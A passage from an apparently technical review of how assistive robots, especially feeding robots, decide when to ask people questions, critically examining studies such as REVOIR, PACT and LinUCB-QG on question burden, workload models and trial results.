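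The small number of questions is weaker evidence of consideration for the person than it seems. Each question carried a penalty of 0.0005 on a scale where a perfect breakfast is worth 1, so 20 more would have lowered the score by only 0.01, or one percentage point of preferences satisfied. With so small a penalty, REVOIR must have stopped mainly because it estimated that another answer would add almost nothing. Stopping for that reason can be sensible, since the model that always asked received 11 times as many answers and did no better than REVOIR without examples.

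Good guesses about the person mattered as much as the rule for asking. REVOIR did best when it kept a separate probability for each preference. When it had no examples and judged whole lists of preferences at once, it satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences with the same rule, about the same as prompting a language model. Even a robot that correctly compares the value of asking with the value of acting can choose badly if the preferences it considers leave out one the person has, such as wanting oat milk.

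Designers also cannot assume that a more capable language model will make the comparison unprompted. In the team's question-answering tests, models allowed to reason for longer asked very few clarification questions. They appeared to use the extra reasoning to improve their answer to their existing interpretation of the question.

### One score for help and questions

*PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single score for how well a robot helps and how much it asks, to compare household robots that help the same people over several days. The score is accuracy, the share of steps at which the robot helps correctly, divided by one plus the number of questions per step.

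For example, a robot with 90% accuracy that asks 0.5 questions per step scores 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.60. A robot with 70% accuracy that asks 0.1 questions per step scores 0.7 / 1.1, or about 0.64, so it ranks higher. Over 100 steps, the first robot gets 20 more steps right and asks 40 more questions. Someone who answers with a nod would probably prefer the first robot, and someone who uses switch scanning might prefer the second, but the score ranks the second higher for everyone.

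Under this formula, an extra question raises a robot's score only if the number of correct steps it adds is greater than the current score. A robot that scores 0.6 must therefore gain more than 0.6 of a correct step from each question, while one that scores 0.3 needs only half as much. This means a worse robot can raise its score with less useful questions, even though they are no easier for the person to answer. A robot that asks one question at every step and always helps correctly scores 0.5, which is lower than the score of a robot that never asks and gets 51% of steps right.

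All mistakes also count equally, whether the robot brings the wrong cushion or the wrong medicine. He and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation, that every question carries the same penalty whether it concerns the person's general intention or a specific object.

The test used ten simulated people in five simulated homes. Each simulated day had 12 one-hour steps. At each step, the robot watched what the person was doing, guessed their intention and the help they needed, and could ask about either before acting. It also kept a record of earlier days and could ask only a limited number of questions per day.

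The main version learned when to ask by trial and error. It earned 1 for correctly acting without asking and lost 1 for acting without asking when it was wrong. A necessary question earned 1 minus a cost c, and an unnecessary one lost c. If e is the probability that the robot would be wrong without asking, these rewards favour a question when

e > (1 + c) / 3.

Even if c is zero, the robot should ask only if its chance of being wrong is more than one in three, because an unnecessary question earns nothing and correct silence earns 1. The designers had therefore built in a penalty for interruption besides the one they labelled the "cost".

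This robot, and another that the team trained with explicit costs for questions and errors, were highly accurate without asking the most questions. They often asked a lot at first and less once they had a record of the person's habits. A version that relied on a prompt with two worked examples was also accurate, but it asked more often than any other. One prompting method that reasoned about its uncertainty asked little and had some of the best scores on later days, although its average accuracy was lower. The formula rewards this kind of result, but whether a person would want a robot that uses this method depends on what help it failed to give.

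### Who answered the questions

None of the simulated people in these tests became more tired, more annoyed or less careful as the questions went on.

| Test | How the simulated person answered | Wrong or careless answers | Change after many questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bıyık and colleagues | A formula chose between two movements | More likely when the movements were close in value | None |
| Ghose and colleagues | A simulated cook followed a recipe | None | None |
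| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, household | A language model answered from a list of preferences | None built in | None |
| He and colleagues | The simulator supplied the true intention or need | None | None |

The formula in Bıyık's simulations allows for mistakes. If the better movement is worth only 0.1 more to the person, they choose it about 52% of the time, and if it is worth 3 more, about 95%. The formula accounts for the difficulty of a question but not for fatigue, because the person is as likely to be right on the thirtieth question as on an equally hard first question.

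He et al. cite earlier checks of their simulated people. In one, real participants could tell 76% of the time that different behaviours came from the same simulated person. In another, the simulated people's intentions resembled the daily routines of real people. These checks support using the simulator to test whether a robot can learn someone's habits. They don't cover how a person responds to being questioned, and in the tests every answer replaced the robot's guess with the truth.

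Nguyen-Hien and colleagues came closest to simulating a careless user. In one version of their question-answering test, the simulated user had a 20% chance, at each question or correction, of brushing it off with a reply such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR didn't account for such replies, but it still gave the highest number of correct answers when the user couldn't correct it afterwards. The team then raised the rate to as high as 90% in tests with a small language model, and REVOIR held up better than methods that simply prompted a model to reason and act.

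However, the chance that a question would be brushed off was the same at every turn, regardless of how many the assistant had already asked. Brushing a question off is also relatively harmless, because the assistant can detect that the reply contains no information. But when a tired person presses the "yes" switch to make the questions stop, the robot receives what looks like a real answer.

The same team checked their simulated user against nine people, who read conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. The people agreed with the simulator on 72 of 89 conversations. They were more lenient, rejecting only 8 of the 18 answers that the simulator had rejected. Six of the other ten answers looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. A robot that relies on corrections may therefore receive fewer from real people than from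 simulated ones, partly because people don't notice every mistake.

A rule for when to ask can look better than it is if it is tested on a simulated person whose answers never become less reliable. Suppose the robot is always 70% sure which fruit the person wants, the right choice scores 20 points more than the wrong one, and each question loses 1 point. The person's first answer is 95% reliable, and each later answer is two percentage points less reliable than the one before. Before subtracting the point for asking, the first question gains an average of 5 points. By the eleventh, the answer is 75% reliable and the question gains 1 point, just enough to offset the point lost by asking. From the fourteenth onwards, the answers are less reliable than the robot's own guess. A robot that assumes 95% reliability throughout will keep asking for all 40 bites and follow every answer. In a test on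 a simulated person whose answers stay 95% reliable, that behaviour would look right.

The simulations can show that a robot follows its rule correctly and that one rule asks fewer unnecessary questions than another for a given penalty per question, but they cannot determine how large that penalty should be. None of these systems based the penalty on people's ratings of the effort of answering, unlike LinUCB-QG, a method that Banerjee and colleagues developed for a feeding robot.

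## Experiments that measure how tiring questions are

LinUCB-QG needs a forecast of how much work the next question will be for the person. To collect data for this forecast, Banerjee and colleagues ran an online experiment in which they gave people another task, interrupted them with questions from an imaginary feeding robot, and asked them to rate the workload after every answer.

The 14 participants with mobility limitations had conditions such as spinal cord injury, cerebral palsy and spinal muscular atrophy. The three occupational therapists imitated the effects of a stroke by holding one arm against the body and limiting the elbow to 30 degrees of movement. The other 89 people had no mobility limitations.

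### A question every minute or two

Each person went through 12 conditions lasting five and a half minutes each. The conditions covered every combination of easy or hard questions, one or two minutes between questions, and three levels of distraction. People either had no other task, added numbers, or transcribed a video, which was the hardest. The distractions stood in for things a person might do during a meal, such as watching television.

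People answered in one of three ways, and each had an easy and a hard version.

| Type of answer | Example of an easy question | Example of a hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Which food is outlined in this picture? | Which of these two pictures shows tofu? |
| Drawing a box | Mark only the strawberry | Mark only the carrot in the bottom right |
| Open explanation | Why did the robot fail to pick up the cantaloupe? | How would you skewer this food with a fork? |

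The 89 people without limitations gave 4,272 ratings, or 48 each. A session therefore contained about as many questions from the robot as a 40-bite meal with one confirmation question per bite. Unlike a meal, it also included five workload questions for each rating, or 240 in total, so any fatigue by the end may have come from the questionnaire.

### A score that leaves out annoyance

The team turned the ratings into a workload score between 0 and 1:

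0.4 × mental or physical demand + 0.2 × time pressure + 0.4 × effort.

People also rated how "irritated, stressed, and annoyed" they were, but the score doesn't include this rating. Someone who found every question easy and unhurried would score 0, even if the questions infuriated them. A robot that relies on the score will treat an easy question as almost no burden, however irritating it is.

The people with mobility limitations and the therapists gave an average rating of 0.40, compared with 0.36 for everyone else (p about 0.00005). This gap is small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. If the ratings were normally distributed, a random rating from the first group would be higher than a random rating from the second about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference between the groups.

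The tiny p-value also overstates the certainty of the difference. The test apparently treated every rating as independent, but the 705 ratings in the first group came from only 17 people. Two or three people who rated everything highly could raise the group's average, and the p-value would not account for how easily that could happen. Another 17 people might show a larger gap or none.

Some of the gap between the groups may come from how the question was worded. The team asked people with limitations how "mentally or physically" demanding a question was, but asked people without limitations only about mental demand, assuming that answering took them hardly any physical effort. On the other hand, the people with limitations gave about 41 ratings each instead of 48. If the missing ratings came from people who skipped questions or stopped early because they were tired, that group's average of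 0.40 is too low.

The paper doesn't report the separate effects of spacing and distraction, or the average score for each type of answer. The experiment varied the things a designer can control, but the paper doesn't show whether waiting two minutes between questions is easier on people than waiting one, or how much worse an open question is than a menu.

### Does the workload build up?

If questions wear people down, a robot should be able to predict the workload of the next question better by taking the earlier ones into account. Banerjee's team built models that allow this to be checked. They divided each condition into steps of ten seconds and predicted each rating as follows:

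predicted workload = a × starting workload + effect of the latest question + effects of earlier questions + a constant.

Each effect depended on the question's difficulty, the type of answer and the distraction. The team estimated all the weights from the ratings and varied how much history the model used, from one step to 30 steps (five minutes). They also tried a model in which workload jumps with each question and then fades, much like the interruption penalty in Ghose's kitchen robot.

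The table gives the prediction errors on ratings the team held back from fitting. For the two models with a memory length, it uses the version that discourages extreme weights, because unrestricted models with long memories often produced absurd predictions.

| Model | Error, people without limitations | Error, people with limitations and therapists |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for everyone | 0.094 | 0.089 |
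| Latest question only | 0.057 | 0.066 |
| Five minutes of questions | 0.058 | 0.069 |
| Jump and fade | 0.074 | 0.081 |

These errors are averages of squared differences, so an error of 0.057 means the prediction is typically off by about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the starting workload and the latest question together improved the prediction a good deal, but adding the previous five minutes did not improve it further. The jump-and-fade model did worse than the latest question alone, possibly because its workload fades to zero, while a real person's may settle above zero.

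The paper uses these figures only to select a model, but they are also relevant to fatigue. They give little support to the idea that workload builds up from one question to the next within a few minutes. They don't rule it out either, because prediction error is a poor way to detect a slow rise. Suppose that each question in a condition raised the score for the next one by 0.02. Over four questions, the score would climb by 0.06, and ignoring the climb would add only about 0.0005 to a model's error. That increase would be too small to detect, because the errors varied by about 0.013 from one test sample to another. Yet if the climb continued at the same rate over 40 questions, it would add 0.78 to a score that cannot exceed 1.

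The wording of the ratings makes a build-up of fatigue even harder to detect. People rated how demanding "the task" was and how hard they had to work at it, not how tired they felt. Someone who was fed up with the questions could still accurately report that naming a strawberry had been easy.

The models also treat each condition separately. By the last condition, a participant has already answered more than 40 questions, but the model counts only the few asked since that condition began. Any tiredness from the previous hour would appear, if at all, in the starting workload, which the model takes as given. Participants were paid and attended only one session. Care recipients may face the robot's questions at three meals a day, and the data cannot show how they would feel about the questions by evening or after a month.

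In the team's simulated meals, workload rises as the robot asks more questions, partly because the team assumed it would. They used a memory of ten steps and required a weight of at least 0.05 on every earlier question, so a question could never lower the predicted workload. In a later trial with a real robot, the model intended for people with limitations used only the latest question.

The team fitted that model to everyone's ratings. Its error was 0.058, compared with 0.066 for a model fitted only to ratings from people with limitations and the therapists. The team concluded that including people without limitations helps. But they tested each model on the kind of data it was fitted to, and 86% of the combined ratings came from people without limitations. The lower error therefore doesn't show that the combined model predicts workload better for the people a feeding robot is meant to help.

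### Half an hour of comparisons

A longer and more demanding series of questions did tire people. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked 10 adults with paralysis how they would want a robot to behave in their kitchen. The participants watched videos of a wheeled robot bringing objects to a person, then said how fast it should move, how often it should announce what it was doing and how far away it should stay. A robot could ask preference questions like these before a meal.

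Each participant tried three ways of answering, in varying order. With a questionnaire, they picked a setting for each stage of the task, and answering took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average. With free comments, they watched the task in stages and said or typed whatever they thought of the robot, which took 6 minutes 16 seconds. With paired comparisons, they repeatedly chose between two versions of the robot's behaviour. Covering every pair required 153 comparisons, but the researchers stopped everyone after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. Participants had completed about 41 by then, or one every 44 seconds or so, and at that pace all 153 would have taken nearly two hours.

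Participants rated the comparisons as more of a burden than the free comments on every scale of the NASA-TLX. The free comments took two minutes longer than the questionnaire, but people found them less mentally and physically demanding. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher for the free comments than for the questionnaire, largely because one participant did them straight after the comparisons and was still exhausted. Without this participant, both averages were lower for the free comments.

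This is only one person, but it shows how tiredness from one series of questions can carry over into the next. A researcher who looked only at the ratings for free comments would have attributed that person's exhaustion to the wrong questions. The models that start afresh with each condition in Banerjee's experiment could produce a similar error.

The experiment is a harsh test of comparisons because a robot doesn't need to show every pair. It can choose each new comparison based on earlier answers, as Bıyık's does. Shankar and colleagues argue that even an adaptive robot would be too demanding for people with severe impairments, but they didn't test one. Ten comparisons at 44 seconds each would take a little over seven minutes, not much longer than the free comments took. Whether ten would be enough depends on how many preferences the robot has to learn.

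People rated the comparisons after half an hour but the other two methods after four to six minutes, so it is unclear how much of the reported effort came from comparing and how much from the length of the session. The team also did not check whether the three methods would have made the robot behave equally well. They used a language model to turn the free comments into rules for the robot, and the participants mostly approved of the result. They could not make the same check for the comparisons, partly because nobody had finished them.

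Free comments suited these participants because they could all speak or type. The comments averaged 73 words, and the longest was 226. At 1.7 words a minute, the average speed that Koester and Arthanat found for switch scanning, 73 words would take about 43 minutes. A questionnaire would probably be better for a care recipient who depends on scanning.

Watching videos also leaves out part of the experience, since the participants were not hungry and no food was getting cold while they answered. Shankar's team do cite research showing that people judge simple robot tasks similarly on video and in person.

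### What makes a series bearable

Two studies with other participants held the number of questions or the time roughly constant and changed the questions themselves.

In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024), 14 people aged 19 to 32 ranked robot movements, three at a time. In some tasks a robot arm handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and in others a small social robot acted out happiness, sadness or anger. After five minutes on each task, the participants rated how easy the robot was to teach and how much it had adapted to them.

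The robot chose the three movements in one of three ways. The first picks the most informative set, as in Bıyık's method. These movements are easy to rank, but many remain unappealing however long the session lasts. The second generates new movements close to those the person ranked highly. These get better over time but can look so similar that people struggle to tell them apart. The third, the team's own method, generates movements close to the person's favourites and then picks three that clearly differ from each other.

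| How the robot chose the movements | Ease of use (0 to 8) | Perceived adaptation (0 to 8) | Overall rank (0 to 2, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most informative | 5.13 | 4.48 | 0.63 |
| Close to earlier favourites | 4.87 | 4.69 | 0.89 |
| Both | 5.50 | 5.18 | 1.48 |

The combined method was significantly better than both alternatives on perceived adaptation and overall rank. On ease of use, it clearly beat only the method that stayed close to earlier favourites.

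The team's simulations suggest why people ranked the most informative questions last. With eight features to learn about, the method that uses these questions learned a simulated person's preferences as well as the other methods did, but the movements it showed were, on average, no better at the end than at the beginning. So a person may teach the robot a lot while seeing little sign of it. Someone in care who has just spent five minutes ranking ways of bringing a spoon to their mouth could reasonably expect the next ones to be better.

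Explaining a question can also make it easier to answer. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) showed 12 young adults pairs of movements by a simulated robot arm carrying a cup of coffee, and asked which they preferred. In some conditions, the researchers used a short message before each series of ten questions to tell participants what the robot was unsure about, such as how far to stay from a laptop, and to ask them to focus on it. Separately, they varied whether the robot's questions targeted gaps in what it had learned.

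| Robot's questions | Workload without explanation | Workload with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.7 | 17.6 |
| Aimed at the gaps | 25.1 | 17.2 |

These are plain averages of the six NASA-TLX scales, from 0 to 100. The explanation reduced the workload by seven or eight points, and people found the questions easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand. Better-targeted questions helped the robot learn but had no effect on workload, though a robot that learns more from each answer may need to ask fewer questions.

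The explanation added one or two sentences for every ten questions, which is worthwhile if the person can read or listen to them without much trouble. It would be less worthwhile if a feeding robot repeated the explanation before every bite.

Despite the lower workload, participants had no significant preference for the explained questions. Some liked being told what to look at, but others felt restricted by having to concentrate on one thing, and one participant, P8, "liked balancing" the different aims. In the team's simulations, the robot learned nothing about trade-offs between aims from answers that considered only one of them, and after the first few questions such answers sometimes made its choices worse. For example, a care recipient asked to judge only the speed of a fork might accept a speed that is fine in itself but makes soup spill.

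The study measured how hard it was to choose more than how well people knew their own preferences. The researchers had told every participant what the robot was supposed to do: keep the cup upright and close to the table, and stay away from the laptop and the person. People who first have to decide how close they want a robot to come may find the same questions more demanding.

### A robot that asks at every turn

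These experiments provide little evidence about annoyance. Apart from Fong's irritated drivers, the clearest evidence comes from outside care. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (2010), Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz had 24 people teach a humanoid robot called Simon to recognise arrangements of coloured paper shapes. A "house", for example, was a pink triangle on top of any square. The person put two shapes in front of Simon and told it whether they made a house.

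In one session, Simon never asked anything. In another, it requested a new example after every one it was given, for instance by asking the person to swap the bottom piece for a large pink circle. In a third, it made a request only when the person's last example had taught it nothing or when few useful examples remained. In the fourth, it waited until the person asked whether it had any questions. People could ignore its requests.

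When Simon asked questions constantly, some people complained of being bombarded, and some felt sidelined in their own lesson. Participants rated control on a scale from 1 (the person has complete control) to 7 (Simon has complete control), and this version averaged 4.46, significantly higher than any of the others. Participants also found it the easiest to teach, and one said it was "really easy because I didn't have to think". This finding comes largely from written comments, since the ratings for ease did not differ significantly between versions.

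People rated all three versions that asked questions as more enjoyable than the one that never did, although the difference was clearest for the version that waited for an invitation. Given a choice between that version and the one that decided for itself when to ask, two thirds preferred to give permission first. The other third preferred to leave the decision to Simon, partly because it took less effort. The order of the sessions may have favored the versions that asked, since everyone started with the one that didn't, while they were still learning how to teach.

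People answered the largest share of Simon's questions when it asked constantly, although Cakmak and colleagues had expected them to be more willing to answer a robot that asked less often. One reason may be that more of the occasional questions were useless. Simon could change only one shape at a time, so it sometimes asked for an arrangement it already understood, as a step towards one it didn't. People often noticed, and these made up most of the requests they declined from the version that decided for itself when to ask. People who had begun by teaching in their own way may also have been reluctant to let Simon take over later.

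Participants may have found constant questions easier to tolerate because the questions left them with less work to do. Without them, only 6 of the 24 people taught the concept exactly, since it is hard to remember which of hundreds of arrangements Simon has already seen. *EgoAsk* treats keeping track of what a robot still doesn't know as a burden in itself.

*EgoAsk* (2026) tests a household robot outside a care setting. People teach the robot unprompted, by answering its questions while they handle the objects, or by answering them afterwards. The hypothesis is that a robot that asks questions frees people from keeping track of what it doesn't know. Asking during the task may also save them from recalling the details later, but it may interrupt them, so the experiment measures the burden of interruption separately. Answering Simon's questions was part of the task its teachers had come to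 do, so the questions did not interrupt them as they could interrupt someone talking over dinner.

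## Trials of a feeding robot that chooses when to ask

Banerjee and colleagues used their workload forecast in LinUCB-QG, which decides whether a feeding robot should ask how to pick up a piece of food or try by itself. They compared it with never asking and always asking, first in simulation and then with 19 people.

### Skewering food as a bandit problem

In a bandit problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", without knowing which one pays best, and learns about a machine only by playing it. In a contextual bandit problem, the gambler also sees a clue before each play, and the best machine depends on the clue.

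The feeding robot takes an image of one piece of food, which a neural network condenses into 2,048 numbers. It then chooses among six ways of using the fork, each combining one of three tilts with one of two rotations. After an attempt, the robot finds out whether that action picked up the food, but not whether the other five would have. It therefore has to divide its attempts between actions that have worked before and actions it knows little about. The success it loses by not choosing the best action every time is called "regret", which at a meal means broken slices of banana and a longer wait for the person eating.

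*PrioriTouch* (2025) applies this approach beyond feeding. It uses a contextual bandit to learn which of several competing objectives a robot should put first when its arm is in contact with someone.

LinUCB-QG adds a seventh option, where the robot asks the person which of the six actions to use. The robot then performs the action the person names and repeats it if the first attempt fails. The team assumed that the person always names the best action.

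### The gap between the two best actions

The method builds on LinUCB, an existing method that never asks questions. For each of the six actions, LinUCB has a formula that estimates the chance of success from the 2,048 numbers. It also calculates a margin of uncertainty, which is wide if the robot has rarely tried that action on similar-looking food. Adding the margin to the estimate gives an upper estimate, and subtracting it gives a lower one. LinUCB always chooses the action with the highest upper estimate, so it tends to try actions whose chance of success is still uncertain.

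LinUCB-QG first finds the two actions with the highest plain estimates. It then takes a cautious view of the best and a hopeful view of the runner-up:

gap = hopeful estimate for the runner-up − cautious estimate for the best.

A large gap means the runner-up could turn out to be much better. The robot asks the person a question when the gap is greater than a weight multiplied by the workload it predicts the person would have after the question.

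Suppose the robot estimates that going straight down has a 0.65 chance of picking up an unfamiliar fruit, with a margin of 0.10, and that tilting the fork has a 0.60 chance, with a margin of 0.25. The cautious estimate for going straight down is 0.55 and the hopeful estimate for tilting is 0.85, a gap of 0.30. The robot asks only if this gap exceeds the weight times the predicted workload. With a weight of 0.5 and a predicted workload of 0.4, the threshold is 0.20, so the robot asks. If the predicted workload is 0.7, the threshold is 0.35, so it acts without asking.

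When it acts, it tilts the fork, because the hopeful estimate for tilting is 0.85, compared with 0.75 for going straight down. A robot that stays silent to spare the person effort may therefore experiment with an action that it estimates is slightly more likely to fail than its safest one.

The gap is the loss in a bad case, where the best action does as poorly, and the runner-up as well, as their margins allow. It differs from the value of information, which is an average over everything the answer might reveal.

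Suppose that going straight down really works either 55% or 75% of the time, that tilting the fork works either 35% or 85% of the time, and that all four combinations are equally likely. With a perfect answer, the robot tilts the fork when tilting works 85% of the time and otherwise goes straight down. Its average chance of success is 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.75, compared with 0.65 without the answer. The answer adds 0.10 to the chance of success, a third of the gap. If each extreme value has only a 5% chance and the plain estimates are right the rest of the time, the answer adds about 0.01, but the gap is still 0.30.

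The team tuned the weight in simulation. A well-chosen weight can compensate for a gap that is usually too large, but not if the gap is three times too large for one food and 25 times too large for another.

The gap also leaves out some benefits of asking. It compares only two actions, so it excludes a third that the robot has hardly tried and that might be the best. It also excludes the benefit to later bites, although learning how to skewer one slice of banana should help with the next. Still, the gap is quick to calculate, and it generally shrinks as the robot gains experience, so the robot should ask less about foods it knows.

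### Nineteen people and three foods

Eighteen of the 19 participants in the trial had no mobility limitations. They were aged 19 to 31, and about two thirds had interacted with a robot before. The other participant was 46 and had developed multiple sclerosis at 19.

Every participant tried all three robots, in varying order. Each robot worked through two plates holding a slice of banana, a baby carrot and a piece of cantaloupe, with up to three attempts at each food. Any of the six actions works on cantaloupe. A carrot needs a firm push with the tines across its length, and a soft slice of banana needs a tilted fork. Participants answered questions aloud and had no other task.

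| Average per plate | Never asks | LinUCB-QG | Always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foods picked up, out of 3 | 2.00 | 2.53 | 2.68 |
| Success per attempt | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Questions | 0 | 1.74 | 3 |
| Rise in workload score | −0.02 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Success as rated by participants, 1 to 5 | 3.03 | 4.06 | 4.67 |

LinUCB-QG picked up 26% more food than the silent robot and raised workload about half as much as the robot that always asked. Both differences were statistically significant. The tests seem to have treated each person's two plates as independent, since 19 pairs could not produce a p-value as small as the one reported for the number of questions. The differences are probably large enough to remain significant under a stricter test.

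The first 1.74 questions added 0.53 foods per plate, or about 0.30 per question. Going from 1.74 questions to 3 added another 0.15 foods, or about 0.12 per question. Workload rose by 0.13 or 0.14 per question in both steps, so each later question added about as much workload as an earlier one but less food.

It is uncertain whether the robot that always asked picked up more food than LinUCB-QG. The team did not test this, and results varied by much more than 0.15 from plate to plate.

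Results also differed greatly between foods, which these averages don't show. The silent robot usually picked up the carrot and the cantaloupe within two attempts but struggled with the banana, so most of the benefit of asking probably came from the banana. LinUCB-QG asked at most once per food, so at least 0.74 questions per plate were about the carrot or the cantaloupe. A robot that asked only about the banana, and picked up as much as the one that always asked, would have gained 0.68 foods with a single question.

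A robot that asked about everything on a randomly chosen 58% of plates, and about nothing on the rest, would ask 1.74 questions per plate, the same as LinUCB-QG. Based on the trial's averages, it would pick up 2.39 foods, have a success rate of 0.66 per attempt and raise workload by 0.22. LinUCB-QG picked up 0.14 more foods and was otherwise almost the same. Asking at random would therefore also produce intermediate results on every measure, which Banerjee and colleagues take as a sign that LinUCB-QG finds a balance.

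If these rates held over 40 pieces of food, the three robots would pick up about 27, 34 and 36 pieces and ask 0, 23 and 40 questions, respectively. LinUCB-QG might ask fewer than 23, because it would learn from seeing the same foods repeatedly. The workload score cannot keep rising at the same rate, since its maximum is 1. The trial was too short to show the level at which it would stop rising.

The workload ratings may also have understated the burden of using the silent robot. The team asked how burdened and how rushed people felt "because of the robot querying you", which leaves out the burden of watching it fail three times to pick up a banana. The paper doesn't report ratings of frustration from the trial, or which robot people would choose to use again.

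### Whether selective asking gives a better balance

In the simulation, the team combined success and workload into one score:

score = s × success per attempt − (1 − s) × rise in workload.

The weight s, from 0 to 1, is the importance of success compared with workload. The simulated robot had to pick up bananas and carrots, which it had not seen in training, and its results came from records of a real robot's earlier attempts. The team also added a simple comparison method that asks less often as it sees more foods, however unsure it is.

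The table gives the average scores when the simulated person's workload followed the model fitted to ratings from people with limitations and the occupational therapists.

| Weight on success (s) | Never asks | Always asks | Asks less over time | LinUCB-QG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.458 | −0.255 | 0.438 | 0.353 |
| 0.5 | 0.396 | 0.113 | 0.387 | 0.347 |
| 0.7 | 0.354 | 0.359 | 0.353 | 0.342 |
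| 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.481 | 0.336 | 0.466 |
| 0.9 | 0.313 | 0.604 | 0.399 | 0.513 |

With the model of people with mobility limitations, never asking had the best average at weights up to 0.6, and always asking had the best from 0.7 upwards. LinUCB-QG did not come first at any of the eight weights the team tried. The averages come from only three runs and many overlap, so they don't prove that LinUCB-QG is worse, but they don't support the claim that it strikes a better balance for these people. With the model of people without limitations, it had the highest average at weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, though its lead at 0.7 was just 0.002.

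The simulated workload changes so much that it may have distorted these results. With the limitations model, it starts at 0.5, falls to 0 if the robot never asks and rises to the maximum of 1 if it always asks. When s is 0.2, the fall contributes 0.40 of the score of 0.458 for the robot that never asks. In the real trial, the robot that never asked and the one that always asked differed by 0.41 in their effect on workload, compared with 1 in the simulation.

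With the other model, the simulated person's workload ends at about 0.23 even if the robot asks about every food. The models therefore predict that people without limitations feel less burdened after all the questions than before them, while people with limitations are completely overwhelmed. Yet the ratings behind the two models differed by only 0.04 on average. The team acknowledges that the models' predictions over time are "not always intuitive".

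LinUCB-QG relies on these predictions. At a weight of 0.7, it asked questions about 87% of foods with the model of people without limitations, and its success rate was 0.67 per attempt. With the limitations model, it asked questions about 33% of foods, and its success rate was 0.34. Banerjee's team presents the drop in questions as a sign that the robot is sensitive to people who find questions more burdensome. But if the model exaggerates that burden, the robot will fail more often for the people who most need it.

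The team also tested whether ratings from people with limitations improve the robot's decisions. They scored the results using the limitations model, with s at 0.4. A robot that used only the ratings from people without limitations scored 0.269. Using everyone's ratings improved the score to 0.373, but a robot that never asked would have scored 0.417.

Applying the same formula to the averages from the real trial gives LinUCB-QG a better result. It scores highest when s is between about 0.43 and 0.49 if success means success per attempt, and between about 0.57 and 0.78 if success means the share of foods picked up within three attempts. The silent robot scores highest below these ranges, and the robot that always asks scores highest above them. Selective asking could therefore be the best choice for some people, depending on how much they minded questions and whether they minded failed attempts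 or only missing out on the food. The team did not ask participants for their own weights.

### The participant with multiple sclerosis

The participant with multiple sclerosis rated LinUCB-QG as more successful than the silent robot, as participants did overall, but rated mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort as low with all three robots. If workload hardly rises whatever the robot does, the formula favours the robot that succeeds most often, which in this trial was generally the one that always asked.

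Banerjee and colleagues suggest two explanations. The robot's questions may have been less of a burden because answering was fairly simple and this person often asks for help in daily life. Or six questions, the most any robot asked, may have been too few to tire anyone. We can't tell which explanation is right from one person's ratings, but they are very different from the simulation, in which constant questions push someone with limitations to the maximum workload.

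LinUCB-QG could not take this person's low ratings into account. The team asked everyone how burdened and rushed they felt before each robot started, but LinUCB-QG assumed a starting workload of 0.5 for everyone. The actual ratings averaged between 1.6 and 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since a higher starting workload generally leads to a higher forecast, the robot probably asked less than it would have with the real ratings.

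In its forecast, the robot also treated every question as an easy multiple-choice question with no distraction. For the participant with multiple sclerosis, it used the model that considers only the latest question. Because the starting workload and question type were fixed, that model predicted the same workload every time. The robot was therefore comparing its uncertainty with a fixed threshold, and it would have behaved the same way whether the person was rested or exhausted. For the other participants, the model used the last five steps, so recent questions could change the forecast.

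One remedy would be to start from the person's own rating and update it occasionally during the meal, though this would require a few more questions. Sensors could make those questions unnecessary, but this participant said wearing equipment such as EEG electrodes, which record brain activity, would add stress.

### A robot that also chooses what to ask about

No other research group appears to have repeated the trial, but members of the same team have developed the idea further. *A Human-in-the-Loop Confidence-Aware Failure Recovery Framework for Modular Robot Policies* (Banerjee, Palempalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a feeding robot that makes four decisions for each bite: which food to pick up, where it is, whether to skewer, scoop or twirl it, and exactly where to put the fork. A mistake in any of them can make the bite fail, so the robot must choose whether to ask and which decision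 to ask about.

Depending on the decision, the robot asks the person to name a food on the plate, tap two corners of a box around it, name the technique or tap the points that guide the fork. The robot stores corrections to the food's name and the technique and reuses them when it sees a similar image, which should reduce repeated questions during a meal.

The robot predicts the workload of each question with the earlier model. It keeps asking as long as

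confidence in the person's answer − confidence in its own decision ≥ λ × predicted workload,

where λ is a scale factor. The team set the confidence in the person's answer to 1. In the main version of the robot, its confidence in its own decision was either 0 or 1, so the left side is 1 when the robot is unsure and 0 when it is sure. The average predicted workload was 0.32, so λ would have to be more than about 3 for an average question to seem too much of a burden. With a smaller λ, the robot would simply ask about everything it was unsure of, and the workload forecast would rarely stop it.

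Ten people without mobility limitations tried this version while wearing resistance bands that restricted their movement. They were more satisfied with it than with a robot that never asked or one that always asked. They also found it less demanding than the robot that always asked and more successful than the one that never asked. But the robot that always asked was more burdensome here than in the earlier trial, because it asked all four questions before picking up the food. The satisfaction question may also have favoured the selective robot, because participants rated how well the robot balanced acting independently "when possible" with asking for help "when required".

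A second trial, with ten more people, was a better test of the workload forecast. The team made the robot's food recognition fail 90% of the time while reporting a confidence of 0.65, and gave most of its other decisions graded confidence scores. They compared a robot that considered both confidence and workload with one that always asked about its least confident decision. The robot that considered both was more successful, and participants found it less work and more satisfying. However, checking the faulty part only required asking people to name a food, which was one of the easier questions, so a preference for easy questions probably helped the robot find the fault. The same preference could slow the robot down when finding a fault requires a harder question.

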